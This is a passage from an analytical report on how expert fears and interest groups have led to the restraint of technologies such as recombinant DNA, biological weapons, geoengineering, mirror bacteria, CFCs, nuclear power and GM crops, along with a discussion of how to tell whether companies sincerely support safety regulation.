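Yew and Judge point out that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's motives. They largely avoid this problem by looking at what a technology does for a company under the law, whatever the company intended. That is enough for a regulator who wants to close a loophole, but predicting whether the company will still support a safety law next year requires knowing why it supports the law now.

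People often judge whether a company sincerely supports regulation by whether it restrains itself before the law requires it. This can mislead, because a company that puts its chance of ruin at 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, may sincerely want a law and still refuse to hold back alone. AI companies that support regulation while continuing to build more capable models could be in this position.

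Which laws a company supports is more revealing. Suppose the same company can support either a strict bill (the regulation described earlier) or a bill that leaves the danger unchanged but shuts out a small rival, raising the company's value from 100 to 104. Its expected value would be as follows.

| | No law | Strict bill | Bill against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company thinks its chance of ruin is 25 per cent | 75 | 78.4 | 78 |
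| Company thinks there is no danger | 100 | 80 | 104 |

A company that believes in the danger slightly prefers the strict bill, while one that only talks about the danger opposes that bill and supports the one against its rival. If a single bill would both reduce the danger and hurt the company's rivals, the company's support for it reveals little about whether it believes in the danger. This is one reason people still argue about DuPont's motives. DuPont was a leading maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and it supported limits on them when it could expect to sell the replacements.

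New evidence can also help show whether a company sincerely holds a belief or is using it as cover. If a convincing study finds that a product is safe, a company that sincerely feared it should lose interest in regulation, even if regulation would still hurt its rivals. One that used the fear as cover will look for another argument for the same law. Similarly, a company that opposes binding rules because the tests are immature should accept such rules once the tests improve. If it raises a new objection every time, immature tests were probably not its reason.

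A company's private statements can also help. If its directors warn legislators of a catastrophe but assure their insurers that the product is safe, they are misleading one of the two.

Officials who change their position are just as hard to interpret. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration began to revive government review of powerful AI models before release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had mocked. Administration officials may have become more worried about the models. But they had also been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency, so they may have wanted to keep control of AI policy in Washington. Worry about the models would become a more likely explanation if they accepted strict state laws alongside a federal review.

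Self-interest can shape even sincere beliefs, because people find it easier to believe what suits them. A director whose bonus depends on sales may honestly put the chance of ruin at 5 per cent, when an engineer with the same evidence and no money at stake would say 25 per cent. The director would still pass all the tests above. A researcher would have to detect this bias by comparing people who have the same evidence but different amounts of money at stake, or by asking the same people before and after they sell their shares.

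## Technologies restrained when few organised interests objected

When a company calls its own product dangerous, its motives are hard to judge because it has money at stake either way. The problem is smaller for technologies that nobody is selling yet. In several such cases, experts came to fear the technology, and the people who could have developed it held back. If ideas can restrain a technology without the help of powerful groups, these cases should show it most clearly.

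### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, has been collecting examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, a technology must have offered substantial value to a person or organisation that passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A product that a firm dropped because it might poison strangers would count, but not one it dropped because it might burn down its own factory.

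The project's researcher, Jeffrey Heninger, has studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial of a vaccine, researchers infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. However, regulators had approved several covid vaccines before anyone tested one this way.

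This caution dates partly from public anger at abusive experiments such as the Tuskegee study, in which American officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. A 1974 law created the boards that now review medical research in the United States. A board will be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but it usually loses nothing by blocking a useful one. So a moral belief from the 1970s now affects research partly because reviewers want to avoid blame. The boards still approve some trials, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

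AI Impacts doubts that vaccine makers were strongly tempted to use challenge trials. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. If so, challenge trials may not meet the project's own rule, since the public lost a benefit that no company could have sold.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, compiled a broader survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason. It includes French hovertrains, radioactive "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas thinks that worries about risk, treaties or public opinion were decisive in only a few cases. In others, the developers expected the technology to fail or cost too much, or lost a dispute within their own government. The survey is good evidence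 that countries often leave promising technologies unbuilt, but weaker evidence that they usually do so out of fear.

### Gene splicing

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment, although no legislator or campaign group had taken an interest in it.

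In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. The moratorium had delayed some of the most exciting research in biology by about seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded.

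Participants at Asilomar feared an epidemic, but the historian Luis Campos says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that they did not start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

Gene splicing soon became valuable. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before the NIH issued its rules. By 1978 the company had made human insulin in bacteria. The NIH began to relax the rules that winter and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Congress considered bills that would have covered private companies too, but scientific societies lobbied against them and none became law.

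Money may have ended the restraint, but the evidence about the danger was changing at the same time. In one experiment, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Biologists who had sincerely feared gene splicing would have relaxed after such results even if nobody had been making money from it. We could learn more from the case if the risk had still looked serious while the profits grew.

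### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work, such as vaccines. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had argued that these weapons added little to American security and could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten American cities. The president's scientific advisers also favoured giving up the weapons, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use them. The army made the weapons itself, so no large manufacturer stood to lose a contract.

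Nixon could renounce biological weapons on his own authority. He was also giving up less than it might seem. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam gave him a political reason to concede something on related weapons. The scientists' argument probably helped him see that he could give up biological weapons without losing much.

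The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections. Scientists including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that gene splicing could produce better weapons, and the leaders then set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Expert ideas influenced both governments, but the Soviet experts argued for more weapons. AI Impacts gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

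In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Western governments did not learn the scale of its biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. No evidence has emerged that the United States rebuilt an arsenal in response. American restraint therefore lasted after biological weapons had become more powerful and a rival had broken the treaty banning them, although the United States kept its nuclear weapons throughout.

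### Geoengineering experiments

In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested cooling the planet by putting sulphur particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. For three decades most climate scientists avoided the subject, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. That changed in 2006, when a leading climate journal published an essay on the idea by Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on the topic rose more than twentyfold within two years.

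Outdoor experiments have remained much harder to carry out. Harvard researchers planned one called SCoPEx, in which they would release up to about two kilograms of material such as chalk dust from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. An advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

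No industry had campaigned against SCoPEx, but the Saami Council and the environmental groups are interest groups in this report's sense. They spread an objection that many scientists shared, so the objection had its effect at least partly through interest groups. These groups had little money and no formal power over Harvard. They succeeded because the people running the experiment had agreed to listen to objections, which a military laboratory or a company with impatient investors might not do.

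Opponents of geoengineering experiments often object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts points out that this is partly because opponents have prevented even small tests. The restraint can therefore sustain itself as long as everyone respects it, but it appears to be weakening. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research that included small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million.

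### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as the "left-handed" amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could grow much like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems might fail to stop it because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

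Chemists at Purdue University warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but few people took notice. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, and the idea of making mirror bacteria delighted them. The foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards a mirror cell, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), and Chinese and European funders supported related research. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room.

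Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, including work on mirror life. Accounts differ on where the concern about mirror life began. Ornes says someone at Open Philanthropy suggested looking into it, while Zimmer (2024) describes Esvelt taking his worries to the organisation's biosecurity experts.

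Esvelt explained his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. The group that examined the question grew to include Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, and Glass. Both had been trying to build a mirror cell, and both concluded that nobody should finish one. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as defenders of free research who rarely call for a ban.

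Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024. They argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that building one was at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support the attempt. Adamala later said that virtually everyone who had wanted to make mirror cells had agreed not to, according to the Slashdot report *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

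Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since ruled out paying for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.

The strongest government decision came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes biological agents more harmful. According to the policy's footnotes, this includes creating mirror organisms, though stopping all such work by American organisations would require legislation. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

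The warning about mirror life was only one cause of this policy. The policy carries out a 2025 order by President Trump on dangerous pathogen research, a subject that had become much more contentious after covid, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) explains. The scientists had briefed the White House, but officials were already writing a ban to which they could add mirror organisms. In a calmer political climate, the same briefing might have led only to a report.

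Huxiu reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary published in The Straits Times in October, notes that there is no binding global ban either, and that funding restrictions often do not affect private work. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons is one possible basis for a ban, but its members' 2025 meeting ended in procedural deadlock, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

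Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so the restraint has not faced a serious test, but the technologies that would help are improving. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell made from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was made of ordinary, not mirror-image, molecules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone might still pursue mirror life because they reject the scientists' warnings, think they can control the risk or want a weapon. It therefore recommends that the United States work closely with China and avoid anything that looks like the start of a race.

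### Scientists as an interest group

Scientists could themselves be counted as an organised interest, with grants, careers and reputations to protect. This may partly explain Asilomar, since biologists who wrote their own rules had a better chance of avoiding stricter ones from Congress, and they later lobbied against such rules. But Berg had postponed his experiment in 1971, well before Congress took an interest.

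The objection is weaker for mirror bacteria, because Adamala and Glass turned against their own project. They may have wanted to protect synthetic biology from a scandal, and the warning in *Science* proposes no new restrictions on mirror molecules or on most research into synthetic cells. However, someone outside the field who accepted the analysis could have proposed the same limits, since the danger comes from organisms that can reproduce.

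The scientists later became organised. Some of them co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports research and discussion about the risks and receives money from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others. The fund asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to hold a workshop on mirror life. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. The warning now has an organised group promoting it, and part of its influence on governments has probably come through that group.

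But Adamala and Glass changed their minds about their own work before this campaign existed. Open Philanthropy helped fund research into the danger, but neither Ornes nor Zimmer describes it pressing the two biologists to stop. Their decision is probably the clearest example in these cases of an idea directly changing what developers do. It was possible because very few people could build a mirror cell, and the people making the argument could talk to many of them in person. AI Impacts likewise concludes that scientists have most influence over a technology early, when the field is small and a few prestigious people can change its direction.

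### How much there was to give up

These technologies may also have been easy to restrain because they were not worth much to the people who gave them up. Mirror bacteria fit this explanation best. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* calls interest in them "currently academic" and identifies no beneficial use that would offset the risks. Mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

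Scientists agree much less about the potentially useful parts of this research. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they could produce medicines more efficiently. Zhu also believes mirror organisms are far beyond present science, so the disagreement is partly about risk. Still, scientists can more easily agree to give up a bacterium with no obvious use than a tool that might make drugs cheaper.

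Geoengineering is a better candidate for a technology with real value. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and AI Impacts estimates the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even with the lowest benefits and the highest cost, a country that received 2 per cent of the benefits would gain $20 billion a year, twice the cost of paying for the whole project alone. Free riding therefore cannot fully explain why no country has gone ahead.

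Most of that benefit lies in the future, however, and a country that acted alone might face sanctions or be blamed for the next drought. The estimate also assumes that geoengineering works. A government that doubts this, or expects other governments to retaliate, has little incentive to use it.

Maas suggests that developers hold back more easily when a technology would take a long time to build, has an uncertain payoff and offers no profitable products along the way. Mirror bacteria fit this description almost perfectly. Gene splicing stopped fitting it within a few years, because companies could sell insulin long before anyone had worked out everything the technique could do.

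### Warnings that people ignored

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for technologies that somebody had resisted. This is a sensible way to show that restraint is possible, but it cannot show how often warnings succeed, because it leaves out warnings that everyone ignored.

A list of technologies that developers dropped after experts warned about them cannot show whether the warnings mattered unless it is compared with what happened to technologies nobody warned about. Suppose experts warn about 40 technologies and developers drop 10 of them, or 25 per cent. If developers also drop 100 of 400 technologies that nobody warned about, the rate is the same, and the warnings may have made no difference. If they drop only 20 of the 400, or 5 per cent, the 10 cases are much better evidence that the warnings had an effect.

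Maas points out a bias in the other direction. People remember weapons that governments built and arms control that failed, but a machine that nobody built may get only a footnote in the historical record. Historians may have missed many quiet decisions to hold back. Counting them would make restraint look more common, but not necessarily restraint out of fear, since developers also quietly drop projects when they run out of money.

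The warning about mirror organisms failed in 1992, but the same idea succeeded in 2024. By then it had a funder, a group of prominent scientists and a 299-page report behind it, none of which the Purdue chemists had. But scientists had also come much closer to building a mirror cell. Relman told Ornes that the danger had been almost entirely theoretical 20 years earlier. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the idea needed supporters or just a more plausible threat.

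President Truman faced a similar choice over the hydrogen bomb but decided differently from Nixon. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an urgent effort to build the bomb, partly on moral grounds. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Like Nixon, he could decide alone, his military chiefs wanted the weapon, and no consumer industry depended on the outcome. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, other prominent scientists were urging him to build the hydrogen bomb, and he feared that the Soviets would get it first. Nixon could give up biological weapons and still have nuclear ones, whereas forgoing the hydrogen bomb could have left the Soviets with a more powerful weapon than any the United States had.

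## Technologies restrained against the wishes of an industry

No company lost a market when Nixon gave up biological weapons. A technology is harder to restrain when companies already have factories and customers, or at least large contracts. Chemical companies were already selling CFCs, power companies were building reactors, seed companies were shipping genetically modified soya, and Boeing was designing a supersonic airliner when people came to fear these technologies. Some governments restricted them anyway, and the order of events helps to show why.

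### CFCs, from the hypothesis to the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases with low toxicity that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont, which made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's, called the hypothesis unproven but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

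Shoppers and their suppliers acted on CFCs before the government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other makers of household products followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978. DuPont resisted with a well-funded publicity campaign, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

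The belief that CFCs damage the ozone layer led to restrictions on a major use, aerosol sprays, even though the largest CFC maker opposed them. Environmental groups helped and were soon pressing for a ban, and consumers could easily switch to pump sprays. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) describes the early restrictions as essentially costless and requiring no significant research.

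Refrigerators and foam had no such easy alternative. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to limit these uses too, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist it. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of future ozone loss from as much as 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. The EPA did not adopt the proposal, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

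In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine was the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to recalculate the effects of rising CFC production and concluded that it would significantly deplete the ozone layer. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit on emissions. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

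### Why DuPont changed sides

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the ban to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He argues that they persuaded some decision-makers directly and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made policy. In his account, they also influenced DuPont and the United States, which changed the situation other firms and governments faced. Haas relied on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme.

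Other scholars emphasise DuPont's commercial prospects. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue that regulation works best when the regulated firms gain from it. They call these situations "Stiglerian", after George Stigler, and contrast them with "Olsonian" ones, where the benefits are spread thinly across many people.

CFCs fit the Stiglerian description well. The end of CFC sprays had left American CFC producers with too much capacity, so profits were poor. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. But these companies needed a ban to create a market for substitutes. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at five times the price would add only $8 to the cost, which buyers would hardly notice, but a refrigerator maker free to choose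 would still buy CFCs.

In a popular version of this argument, DuPont already had substitutes ready. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes. There were few of either before 1987, and the number of patents was not rising. She then compared the substitutes with air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes increased by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500 per cent. When the comparison group was constructed differently, the increases were 135 and 180 per cent.

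Patents rose gradually after the treaty created a market, and the increase did not become statistically clear until 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they would have rushed to patent. The expiry of DuPont's CFC patents cannot explain the timing, because they ran out in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998).

DuPont could still have hoped to profit from chemicals it had not finished developing. In its September 1986 statement, it estimated that it could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years with the right incentives. But its research spending on substitutes did not yet suggest a major commitment. Smith reports that this spending, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until 1988. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.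 The two sources disagree about the 1970s. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner gives $70 million over five years, so the size of DuPont's head start is uncertain.

DuPont reversed its position on CFCs within three weeks in March 1988. Several senators had asked the company to stop making them, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a hostile paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes him as writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

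DuPont's skills, its spare capacity and the likely price of substitutes did not change between 4 and 24 March, but the scientific evidence did, which favours Haas's explanation of the timing. DuPont later told Congress that the panel's findings had prompted the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are more sceptical. They point out that managers knew the report would lead to stricter rules, that one vice-president wanted DuPont to get public credit for acting first, and that the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986.

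DuPont's change of position in 1986 is harder to interpret. EPA officials said that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. DuPont had reason to prefer a treaty, since American manufacturers had lost about a fifth of the world market after the aerosol ban while European rivals carried on. In its 1986 statement, DuPont stressed that controls raised questions of trade and fairness between countries. Minutes showing whether managers discussed profits before or after they saw Steed and McFarland's results would help to explain the change. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on the recollections of DuPont officials, who had a reputation to protect.

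DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, stood to profit from regulation only because people believed that CFCs destroyed ozone. Without that belief, governments would not have restricted CFCs, and the expensive substitutes would have had few buyers. Much of the belief's effect on the treaty probably came through DuPont's interest in regulation, but some may have been direct. President Reagan overruled opponents of the treaty within his own administration, and Dugoua notes the suggestion that he did so partly because he had twice had skin cancer removed.

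Companies continued to influence the rules after 1987. Falkner argues that governments depended on them to learn which cuts were feasible. The original treaty did not restrict HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and these became a large part of the industry's plans. The British company ICI committed more decisively than DuPont to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. European governments later pressed to phase out some of the transitional substitutes early, while the United States, which had earlier led the campaign against CFCs, became more cautious.

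DuPont did not get everything it wanted. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Also in 1990, governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. The restraint has lasted, apart from some illegal production that scientists detected in the 2010s.

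### Reactors in countries with similar fears

Nuclear power frightened people in several rich countries at about the same time, but their governments made different decisions. James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) compares the United States, Sweden and France, which all had ambitious plans for reactors in the early 1970s and broadly similar public opinion about nuclear power. By the mid-1980s, France was getting most of its electricity from reactors, American companies had stopped ordering them, and Sweden had promised to close its own.

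Jasper concluded that the beliefs of officials and politicians mattered more than those of the public. In France, engineers who saw nuclear power as the natural next step in progress ran the state electricity company and had allies in government. In the United States, people who judged reactors by their costs and benefits had more influence, and utilities had to justify their spending to investors and state regulators. In Sweden, nuclear power became a moral question that divided the political parties. When François Mitterrand's Socialists won power in France in 1981, they cancelled one unpopular plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, but kept most of the nuclear programme, which many of their supporters had opposed.

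Herbert Kitschelt gave more weight to political institutions in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which added West Germany to the same three countries. He asked how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well governments could carry it out. French governments gave protesters few openings and could build what they planned, so protesters achieved little. Swedish governments were more open and equally capable, so opposition changed policy substantially. In the United States, opponents could use hearings and courts to slow a programme that the federal government did not control. West Germany offered fewer such openings, but its courts and state governments could still block projects, and large protests helped produce a stalemate.

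The two explanations are compatible, since institutions help determine whose beliefs count. Neither is easy to test with three or four countries. France also had little oil, gas or cheap coal of its own, so it would have lost more than the United States by giving up reactors, whatever its engineers believed.

### Protest and the cost of building

American orders for reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to 4 in 1975. Demand for electricity had begun to grow more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island, which did most to turn the public against nuclear power, cannot have caused the fall in orders because it happened in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

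*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies that regulation has stopped, argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made new nuclear plants uneconomical. In 1973 American officials expected reactors to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at around a fifth since the late 1980s. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight. It adds that costs stayed high because engineers got less practice when fewer plants were built.

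That estimate probably overstates the effect of regulation. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Regulation may have caused some of these expenses, but so may poor management. Reactor construction costs also rose in France, where opponents had little power, although less than in the United States.

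Protest and finance also made each other's effects worse. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion for a reactor when a legal challenge delays it by four years. With interest at 4 per cent a year, the debt grows to

2 × 1.04⁴ = $2.34 billion.

At 12 per cent, it grows to

2 × 1.12⁴ = $3.15 billion.

The same protest therefore costs the utility $0.34 billion at the lower interest rate and $1.15 billion at the higher one. If the utility can absorb the smaller loss but not the larger one, it will abandon the reactor only when it faces both the protest and the higher rate. In that case, as with the ban on the orchard drone, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the outcome between the two causes.

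Opponents sometimes stopped a plant that market forces had not stopped. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which cost several billion dollars, was complete by the mid-1980s, but county and state officials, responding to frightened voters, refused to approve an evacuation plan. In 1989 its owner agreed to close it before it had ever operated commercially.

### Germany's exit

In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-west Germany, and the reactor was never built. Some supporters of the anti-nuclear movement helped found the Green Party in 1980. The Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government, turned against it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The two parties won power together in 1998 and negotiated with the utilities to phase out nuclear power gradually. The phase-out became law in 2002.

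Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors in 2010, as the utilities wanted. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, she suspended the extension within days and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. In June parliament voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022.

Merkel, a former physicist, said that the Fukushima accident had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She also faced an election that month in Baden-Württemberg, where her party lost control of the state to a coalition led by the Greens. The timing fits both a sincere change of belief and a fear of losing votes. But politicians in France and Britain saw the same accident and kept their reactors. Germany differed in that closing the plants already had organized political support before the accident. The Greens,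 a large party, had been founded thirty years earlier partly on opposition to nuclear power, a second party was committed to closing the plants, and Merkel had only recently weakened an existing phase-out law.

The utilities could not prevent Germany's nuclear phase-out, but they sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the final closures only until April 2023. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. Two months later he said he regretted it but it was irreversible. The former operators had begun dismantling the plants and had little wish to restart them, so he has little industry support for reversing the phase-out.

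Other countries reversed course on nuclear power more easily. Sweden decided after a 1980 referendum to close its reactors by 2010, but it had closed only two by then, and parliament voted that year to allow replacements. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Italy shut its plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl, and its voters rejected new ones after Fukushima, but in 2025 its government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back.

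### Modified crops in Europe and America

American farmers began growing genetically modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. Most of the plants either produced their own insecticide or survived a weedkiller. The European Union approved imports of modified soya that April. About two weeks earlier, the British government, which had assured the public for years that beef was safe, had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. When the soya arrived that autumn, Greenpeace and other groups were ready to campaign against it.

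Supermarkets soon joined them. The British chain Iceland announced in 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own products, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new modified crops until 2004.

Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins explained the difference between Europe and America in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003). European consumers were more hostile to genetically modified food, and campaigners in Europe found more ways to influence policy and split the food industry. A few supermarket chains dominated grocery sales in many European countries. They had no seed patents to protect, and they sold food under their own names, which put their reputations at risk. Once the chains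 and food manufacturers turned against modified ingredients, the biotechnology companies had fewer allies. In the United States, farmers, grain traders and seed companies stayed largely united in support of crops that many farmers were already growing.

This account also explains how a scattered public overcame the problem Olson described. A shopper who thinks modified soya is bad for her can buy another brand. She gets the benefit whether or not anybody else does the same, so she has no reason to free ride. The supermarket notices the lost sales and has the money and organisation to respond. People had earlier been able to choose spray cans without CFCs, though the benefit of avoiding CFCs went mostly to others. Few households could choose what kind of power station supplied their electricity, so opponents of nuclear reactors had to use the courts, political parties and demonstrations.

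In two cases that support Bernauer and Meins, the American industry also held back when large buyers objected. Monsanto stopped selling a genetically modified potato in 2001, after fast-food chains and potato-chip makers had refused to buy it. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat, largely because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. American regulators had banned neither crop.

In *Explaining Europe's resistance to agricultural biotechnology* (2004), Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued that European chemical companies had little reason to fight hard against strict European rules on modified crops. These companies earned a great deal from pesticides that the crops might replace, while American companies such as Monsanto led in the new seeds. Strict rules would therefore protect the European companies' existing business.

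This may help explain why resistance to regulation was weak, but not why shoppers were worried or why supermarkets acted when they did. Some European companies also wanted to sell modified crops. The German company BASF spent years seeking approval for a modified potato, obtained it in 2010, and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States two years later. Letters or minutes in which chemical companies encouraged the restrictions would be much better evidence for Graff and Zilberman's argument than market shares, which show only who stood to gain.

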